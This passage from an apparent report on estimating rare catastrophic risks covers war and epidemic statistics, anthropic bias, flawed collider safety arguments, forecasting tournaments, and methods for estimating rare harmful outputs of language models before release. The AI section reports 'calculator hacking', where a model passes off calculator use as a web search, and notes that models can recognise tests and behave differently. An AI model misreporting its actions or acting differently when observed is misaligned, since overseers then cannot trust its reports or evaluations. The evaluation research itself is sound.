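
- At one new war every 1.91 years, about 52 wars begin in a century.
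- About 54 per cent of them exceed 7,061 deaths.
- About 1.6 per cent of those exceed 16.6 million, since (16,634,907/7,061)^(−0.53) is about 0.016.
- The expected number per century is therefore about 0.46, and the chance of at least one is about 37 per cent.

Clauset's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty in the fit, put the chance at 43 per cent.

To test whether the long peace could be due to chance, Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which wars began but drawing each war's battle deaths at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940, even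 though the simulation included no trend toward less deadly wars.

The result does not rule out a real decline. Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but Clauset calculates that this lower rate would have to continue for about another hundred years before anyone could distinguish it from chance. There are too few data to settle the dispute, and someone planning for the next few decades would be unwise to rely on a decline that may not exist.

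Two papers do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the distribution of battle deaths changed at an identifiable point in time. It also tries to locate that point more precisely from how often books use words such as "anti-war", which requires the strong assumption that writing and warfare changed together. *Pi-Change* (2026) examines several kinds of conflict from 1816 to 2007 and concludes that the data support a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts over the past 80 years. Its method gave extra weight in advance to changes in 1914 and 1939, a choice that relies partly on hindsight because those years stand out for what followed them. Neither analysis provides a new tail exponent, and typical wars could become smaller without the worst ones becoming much less likely.

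Escalation may explain why the tail is so heavy. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars fought between 1946 and 2008. In each further year of fighting, a war had about a 10 per cent chance of becoming at least twice as deadly and a 1 per cent chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states were as likely to escalate as to calm down, whatever their size. Simulations that multiplied each year's deaths by a random factor reproduced the historical sizes of wars, while simulations without escalation produced too few large wars between states.

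This multiplying process often produces unbounded domains, and it makes individual wars hard to forecast. In simulations of a hypothetical civil war starting in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most totals fell between 1,000 and a million battle deaths.

### A changing world

Extrapolation usually assumes that future events will come from the same process as past ones. This has not held for epidemics. Marani and colleagues found that the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold between 1600 and 1945, so they let the frequency change but kept the distribution of intensities fixed.

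One example is the 1918 influenza, which killed about 5.7 in every 1,000 people worldwide per year. The fitted curve implies that about 0.35 per cent of epidemics reach that intensity. Around 1918, about three new epidemics appeared each year, so one that intense would be expected every 91 years. At the rate observed between 2000 and 2019, about 0.7 a year, the expected interval is 400 years. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods.

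The 95 per cent range for the 400-year estimate is 332 to 489 years, but it accounts only for errors in the historical data. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, which the paper calls plausible over the coming decades, the estimate would fall to 127 years. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses, cites a model built for insurers that puts the yearly chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 per cent, or once every 100 to 200 years. The 400-year estimate is two to four times as long, even though the 1918 pandemic is one of the best-studied in history.

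Marani and colleagues also estimate a 38 per cent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. The estimate is for a pandemic about eight times as deadly per year as COVID-19 was, which is how deadly they assume it would have been without lockdowns and other measures. For a pandemic with the death rate recorded by mid-2021, the expected interval is only 59 years.

Cirillo and Taleb observe that a conflict in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone. No war before 1945 could have involved nuclear weapons on both sides, so a curve fitted mostly to earlier wars may understate the worst case even if wars have become rarer.

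### Short and biased records

The estimate of ξ depends mostly on a few very large events, whose sizes are often uncertain. Estimates of the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million. The true number may be lower, since the recorded population may have fallen partly because fewer tax collectors were left to count people. Historians also group separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, so many wars appear as one huge war. Wars in the Americas before European contact are missing from the data.

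Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps in the record by randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, and repeating this 100,000 times. In more than 99 per cent of the trials, ξ stayed above 1, so random gaps of this size are unlikely to overturn the conclusion that the tail is heavy. Gaps have more effect on estimates of how often events occur, because events seem to become more common as the record becomes more complete.

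A record can also end in the middle of an event. The pandemic data from April 2020 list COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, below the 200,000 threshold for inclusion in the fitted tail. By mid-2021, Marani and colleagues counted more than 3.5 million deaths, about 27 times as many. The test of the April 2020 data allowed for errors of up to 20 per cent, far less than this increase.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

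People can study only histories that they or their ancestors survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes the worst natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. "Anthropic" refers here to effects that arise because someone must exist to make an observation. The hazards they consider include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

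In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humans have a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain humans, the proportion with a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this proportion is about 0.09, and survivors who took it as the probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record cannot be used to estimate the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

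Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out some of the evidence, because long survival is more likely if catastrophes are rare. Suppose that humans have survived ten periods, with one catastrophe, and that Q is again 0.1. If we consider only histories in which humans survive, a catastrophe rate of about 53 per cent per period best explains this record. But the chance of surviving ten periods at that rate is about 0.16 per cent, against 39 per cent if the rate is 10 per cent. Including the chance of survival cancels the correction exactly, so the best estimate is the observed rate of one in ten.

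Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in a given period and Q the probability of surviving one. With k catastrophes in n periods and no extinction, the probability of the record is proportional to P^k · (1 − P)^(n − k) · Q^k. Q^k does not depend on P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. Thomas compares this to estimating the bias of a coin while a dog sometimes barks at heads. The dog's silence adds no information about the bias if the number of heads is already known.

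Researchers still disagree about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues treat it as a condition that every observer meets, whatever the risk. Thomas argues that people's actual evidence matters even if they could not have had any other. This seems right when the alternative hypotheses make survival much less likely. The dispute hardly matters for some hazards, because other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts by counting asteroids with telescopes, and the count does not depend on whether an earlier impact killed anyone.

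Long survival is evidence only about dangers that were present throughout that period. Humanity's two hundred thousand years without extinction are therefore little help in estimating the risk from a newly invented machine.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Physicists faced a danger of that sort when they planned new particle colliders. There was no record of accidents to extrapolate from, so they had to argue from theory that a disaster was very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

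P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Allowing for mistakes matters less when the calculated probability is larger, but it can still be important for a dyke. If engineers calculate a yearly flood risk of 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about double what they calculated.

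Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues infer from retraction rates in biomedical journals that at least one paper in a thousand probably has a serious flaw.

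Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, but deriving the probability from that fact took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

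Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival could not count as evidence of safety, since observers always find that their planet has survived. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposed another way to put an upper bound on the risk. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from colliders is less than one in a trillion per year. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Thomas replies that the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate of catastrophes, and also rejects the original objection. Experts have disagreed about both the objection and the alternative argument, which is a good reason not to treat the chance of a flawed argument as negligible.

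Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay under that limit. They argued that nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low, though they did not claim that it was higher.

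This is the most doubtful part of the case made by Ord and colleagues. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make a disaster likely, and without a limit on how seriously to take unknown dangers, the same reasoning might rule out even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more suspect than holding it. Physicists had at least described possible ways for the colliders to cause a disaster. How much weight to give those mechanisms is a matter of judgement, because the formula does not determine it.

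The formula does show why extremely small numbers should carry little weight. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the total probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹². Replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻⁵⁰ would not change that estimate.

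A second argument can reduce the risk much more than extra precision in the first. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings gives no probability but makes several arguments that the collider is safe. Black holes from the collider should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic rays. Even if that reasoning failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The real gain is smaller because arguments that share a theory can fail together.

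## Estimating rare failures of AI models before release

Developers can look for rare failures in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by sending it as many test queries as they can afford before they release it. Physicists had no safe way to run a new collider repeatedly and count the disasters. Most tests of language models are still far smaller than real use, however. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing even one such answer, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will give about a hundred of them daily.

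A model that doesn't fail in testing may still fail many times a day after release. If a model's true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 queries would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. At a billion queries a day, that failure rate would mean 300,000 failures a day.

### Counting failures in realistic tests

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large, realistic test in which the company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another language model checks the new replies for specific kinds of misbehaviour, and the company uses the share of replies with each kind as its forecast.

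In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, fixing their forecasts before looking at the actual rates. OpenAI puts the median error of such forecasts, across several models, at a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

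OpenAI does not expect this approach to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Estimating the rate of rarer failures requires methods that do more than count observed failures.

### The Gumbel-tail method

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same query can therefore get a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always picked the most likely token, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful reply, but 74 per cent got at least one when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request.

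The chance that a single reply to a query shows the unwanted behaviour is that query's elicitation probability. It measures how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure has occurred yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities with the Gumbel-tail method, whose name comes from one of the distributions in extreme value theory:

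1. Collect test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the proportion of queries that exceed it.
5. Extend the line to a proportion of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

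The result is a forecast of the elicitation probability, p, of the riskiest of n queries. Fitting a straight line means assuming that the shape parameter ξ of the scores is 0, as the Dutch committee did for sea levels. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies ln p by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. Two more such increases give a p of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 per cent, for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

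Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models from Anthropic, using queries that sought information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would write one specific sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

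Even if the riskiest query is unlikely to cause a failure, small risks across many queries can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The researchers checked their extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six. They think the line would still hold that far out, but a line through ten points is weak evidence for that.

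### Importance sampling from an unsafe model

Elicitation probabilities are expensive to measure when they are small. If a query leads to a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, 500 replies have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing replies from a different model that fails often, and then giving each failure a weight that corrects for the difference. With k replies, x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

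(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe model would. Suppose half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe model as from the original. Then about 250 of 500 replies sampled from the unsafe model are harmful, each with a weight p(x)/q(x) of 1/5,000, and the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

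Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model from the original one. They record the original's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and calculate the average difference between those for safe and unsafe examples. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. If they add too much, the model writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, and these get weights close to zero. To limit this, they mix in the original model's token probabilities or let the unsafe model write only the opening of the reply. They search for the settings that give the least variable estimates.

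The method estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a given query, using a judge (another language model) to label replies as harmful or harmless. In tests on five models, 1,000 weighted replies generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies and can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 of them. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because at a probability of 10⁻⁴ even 10,000 ordinary replies contain only one failure on average.

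They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the riskiest rewording. An estimate for a single wording is thus a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use, so a developer needs estimates for many queries. The developer could then use these in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues.

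Outsiders cannot use this method on a model whose internal workings are secret. The method also produces severe failures on purpose, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may itself be dangerous. The danger matters little when the failure is only text that nobody reads, but it matters a lot when the model can act on real computer systems.

### Searching a model's activations

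Importance sampling can also search for unusual inputs instead of unusual replies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that always pick the most likely token, and estimated how often random inputs would make them produce a particular token. They established the true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

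Importance sampling gave the best results, but it can return an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of the probability of a chosen hash, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search among activations instead of texts. Their method breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

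1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record its activations just before the output, and describe them with a heavy-tailed distribution.
2. Score each set of activations by how close the chosen token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Start with 2,000 sets, keep the 40 per cent with the highest scores, and copy these until there are 2,000 again.
4. Change each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the score needed to survive and most steps that would make it implausible under the distribution.
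5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen token is the top choice, and multiply the surviving proportions.

If 40 per cent survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million.

The errors varied widely from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (factors of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and the type of input. An older method by Wu and Hilton, which recombines parts of recorded activations, had less scattered errors but tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. The older method did better when they penalised underestimates more, as a developer worried about a catastrophic failure might, and it was 300 to 400 times faster.

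Some of the new method's advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the tokens whose true probabilities were least certain. These probabilities are hard to measure because even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. The models had at most four layers, far fewer than commercial models have. Some of the activations that the search finds may also not correspond to any possible text.

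### Training models to fail predictably

The Gumbel-tail method can also produce forecasts that are consistently too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can arise because the tail is curved or the test set lacks a rare kind of query that appears in use. A better forecasting formula may not make up for a missing kind of query, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead.

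During training, the method repeatedly splits a collection of queries into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. It forecasts the highest risk scores in the large set from the small one, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. This error can also shrink because the model becomes more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score.

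They tried this on a small language model with instructions to keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, which is about an eightfold reduction in the error itself. In a simple game where an agent must avoid rare traps, the squared error fell 14-fold and the error itself about fourfold.

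The training had mixed effects on other performance. The agent in the game improved its average score by 27 per cent. The password training changed the language model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much as standard safety training did by one measure, and about half as much by another. In the first runs on the toxic prompts, both kinds of training ruined the models' replies because the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to the wrong token. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal but reduced the squared error only about threefold.

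A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found that the original version revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

### Where repeated sampling stops helping

Rare failures of a language model can be much easier to estimate than rare wars. A developer can run the same query 10,000 times, measure how close it comes to causing a failure, and check a forecast against billions of further runs. Historians have only one record of past wars, and cannot rerun July 1914 to see how often it ends in peace. The model also stays the same until its developer changes it, whereas the causes of war may shift before enough wars have occurred to reveal the change. Estimating model failures is easier as long as three conditions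 hold.

Each method needs a rule that labels a reply as a failure or not, so it cannot count a kind of failure that nobody has described. Calculator hacking, for example, was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release, but the company established this only afterwards. A yes-or-no label also ignores how much harm a failure does, so a developer with an accurate failure rate can still be in Taleb's fourth quadrant.

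The queries a model receives after release must also resemble those in the test. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculate that changes in users' queries would have caused errors of only about a factor of 2.5 at most if their simulation had reproduced the real service perfectly. However, attackers adapt their queries to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack on the password, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

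Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but almost all traditional evaluations. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use. This would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities.

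These methods work best for single replies. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, changes its own circumstances. Small risks add up over those steps, and one wrong action can make the next more likely. Angell and colleagues outline a version of importance sampling for longer conversations, which multiplies the weights from every turn. The product of many weights can vary enormously between samples, so a few samples might largely determine the estimate.

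Testing agents with live tools can also do real damage, so OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools in simulated coding sessions. When that model had access to the original files and a database of past tool responses, attempts to tell simulated sessions from real ones succeeded little more often than chance. These sessions came from OpenAI's own employees and had detailed records to draw on. If a new agent does something no earlier agent has done, the simulating model has to invent the consequences.

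## Forecasts by skilled people and by AI systems

A government that wants to know whether two countries will be at war next year can ask people for a probability that takes account of this year's troop movements and speeches. A curve fitted to past wars gives only a long-run rate, and the year cannot be repeated to count how often war occurs. Forecasting tournaments measure how good people's forecasts are, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from events that are neither very rare nor extreme.

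### Making, scoring and combining forecasts

A tournament question must have a clear answer by a set date. One from 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. In a prediction poll, forecasters give a probability and revise it as often as they like, and the organisers reward accuracy and give quick feedback. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which describes experiments with both, reports that the best polls were often at least as accurate as markets when the organisers also used the best methods to combine forecasts.

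The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Before the US Senate elections of November 2026, forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong tournament records, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52 per cent chance of winning in Iowa. Prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the scores were

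- Good Judgment: (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23
- Polymarket: (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for Good Judgment and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. One election is little evidence of a lasting difference, because the same national swing affects every race.

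Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when f equals p.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that well-calibrated forecasts can still be worthless. In a sport without draws, a forecaster who gives every team a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. Someone who gives one team a 100 per cent chance in every match, and is wrong once in a hundred matches, is less well calibrated but far more useful. The Brier score, on which lower is better,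 reflects this difference by giving the first forecaster 0.25 and the second 0.01.

A low Brier score can be misleading for rare events. If one country in a hundred has a coup each year, a forecaster who gives every country a 1 per cent chance scores about 0.0099 without knowing anything about any of them. A fair test compares a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

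Organisers then combine the individual answers, so that some of the errors cancel. For yes-or-no questions, the forecasting platform Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Tetlock's team also found reasons to move the combined forecast further from 50 per cent. If ten people with different evidence all say 70 per cent, someone who had all their evidence would usually be more confident. One way to make this adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70 to 30 into 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent.

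Taking the median of forecasts and squaring the odds can both hide a rare danger. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and the tenth, who has noticed something, says 20 per cent, the median is still 0.1 per cent, while the mean is about 2 per cent. Squaring the odds would reduce the mean to about 0.04 per cent.

### The US intelligence tournaments

The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from tournaments that IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams answered more than 400 questions, including whether the Assad government in Syria would fall, how far German and Spanish bond yields would diverge during the Greek debt crisis, and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South and East China Seas.

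The organisers wanted questions on which skill could make a difference, so they chose events that experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues explain that almost nobody can beat chance when predicting whether share prices will rise tomorrow, while nearly everyone can correctly say that a nuclear war will not kill 100 million people tomorrow.

Tetlock and Mellers's team won by training forecasters, identifying the most accurate ones and improving how it combined their answers. The best became known as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The team's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of the official control group, the competing teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

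Someone who always put 55 per cent on the correct outcome would have a Brier score of about 0.20. Putting 61 per cent on it instead would cut that score by 25 per cent, and putting 75 per cent on it would cut the score by 70 per cent. IARPA supervised the data collection and scoring, so the gains do not depend on the team scoring itself. The gains show skill on short-term questions with moderate probabilities.

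Officials who use such forecasts may be much less well calibrated. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). They were heavily overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only about 60 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training improved their judgements substantially. An official who treats 90 per cent as near certainty will not prepare for the other outcome, so reducing overconfidence could help even with events that nobody can forecast well.

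### Taleb's objection

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb praised Tetlock's early tournaments for showing that political experts were badly calibrated. He has been much harsher about the later ones. With Bar-Yam and Cirillo, he called using tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory instead. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematical reason for this objection.

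Suppose that K is a threshold, such as a million deaths, and P_K is the probability that an event exceeds it. The expected loss above the threshold, G_K, is the sum of all losses beyond K, each weighted by its probability. It splits into two parts:

G_K = K · P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first part is what the expected loss would be if every event that passed the threshold stopped exactly there. The integral adds the losses beyond it. In a Pareto tail with α above 1, P_x is P_K · (x/K)^(−α), the integral comes to K · P_K/(α − 1), and the total is

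G_K = K · P_K · α/(α − 1)

The total is 1.5 times the first part when α is 3, and 11 times when α is 1.1. If forecasters correctly put the chance of a war with more than a million deaths at 2 per cent, the first part is 20,000 deaths. The expected loss is then 30,000 deaths when α is 3 and 220,000 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the size of the event.

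The probability can even fall while the expected loss rises. If the chance of such a war dropped to 1 per cent while α dropped from 3 to 1.1, an accurate forecaster would report that the probability had halved, but expected deaths would rise from 30,000 to 110,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a bet on whether an event happens cannot protect against its size, and that skill at estimating P_K provides no information about G_K.

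Their second argument is that forecasting an "event" such as a war does not specify its size, since a war can kill 200 people or a million. Setting a threshold does not solve the problem if the probability is uncertain. In a Pareto tail with exponent α, the size that events exceed with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). If a forecaster's probability is twice the true value, the corresponding size is too small by a factor of about 1.26 when α is 3, but about 3 when α is 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics.

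Taleb and colleagues also show that bounded uncertainty about the probability can make the average size infinite. If the true probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this happens whenever α is 1 or less. The result depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to probabilities very close to zero, and the average becomes finite if size has a limit, such as the world's population. Still, a modest error in a probability can correspond to a very large error in the estimated number of deaths.

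### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had already answered the "masquerade" charge in 2022. They wrote that they had set out to help analysts answer short-term questions and had never meant to estimate the whole tail. They compared the criticism to dismissing an invention that improves eyesight by 30 per cent because people still cannot see predators miles away.

They described the two programmes using signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell real threats from false ones separately from the decision about when to sound an alarm. The true-alarm rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Sounding the alarm more readily catches more threats but also produces more false alarms. Better forecasters catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms.

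Tetlock and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. The last two columns below show what their rates would imply if one suspected threat in a hundred were real, a case they did not calculate.

| True-alarm rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False alarms per true alarm, superforecasters | False alarms per true alarm, ordinary forecasters |
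|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 32 | 61 |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 59 | 79 |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 90 | 96 |

Tetlock and colleagues see their work as complementary to Taleb's because they lower the false-alarm rate for any given true-alarm rate, while he persuades people to tolerate more false alarms when the whole system is at risk. But the table shows that superforecasters help much less at the high true-alarm rates Taleb would insist on for threats of ruin. Using them almost halves the false alarms for someone willing to miss half of the real threats, but avoids only about 6 per cent of the false alarms for someone who insists on catching 99 per cent of the threats.

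The curves also depend on forecasters keeping their skill outside the 10 to 90 per cent range. Tetlock and colleagues admit sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their training to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knows at what probability this happens, because nobody had tested it by 2022. They also argue that anyone who chooses which threats to prepare for relies on probabilities, stated or not.

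In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues reject the proposed reconciliation. Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about a paper they wrote together in 2013. Tetlock remembers it as an attempt to combine their approaches, while Taleb says it denied that the approaches were complementary in unbounded domains. Taleb and colleagues add that false alarms are a useful concept in medicine but not in insurance, where the size of the loss matters. They ask for proof that better probabilities help anyone make decisions, and doubt that raising the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any military plan.

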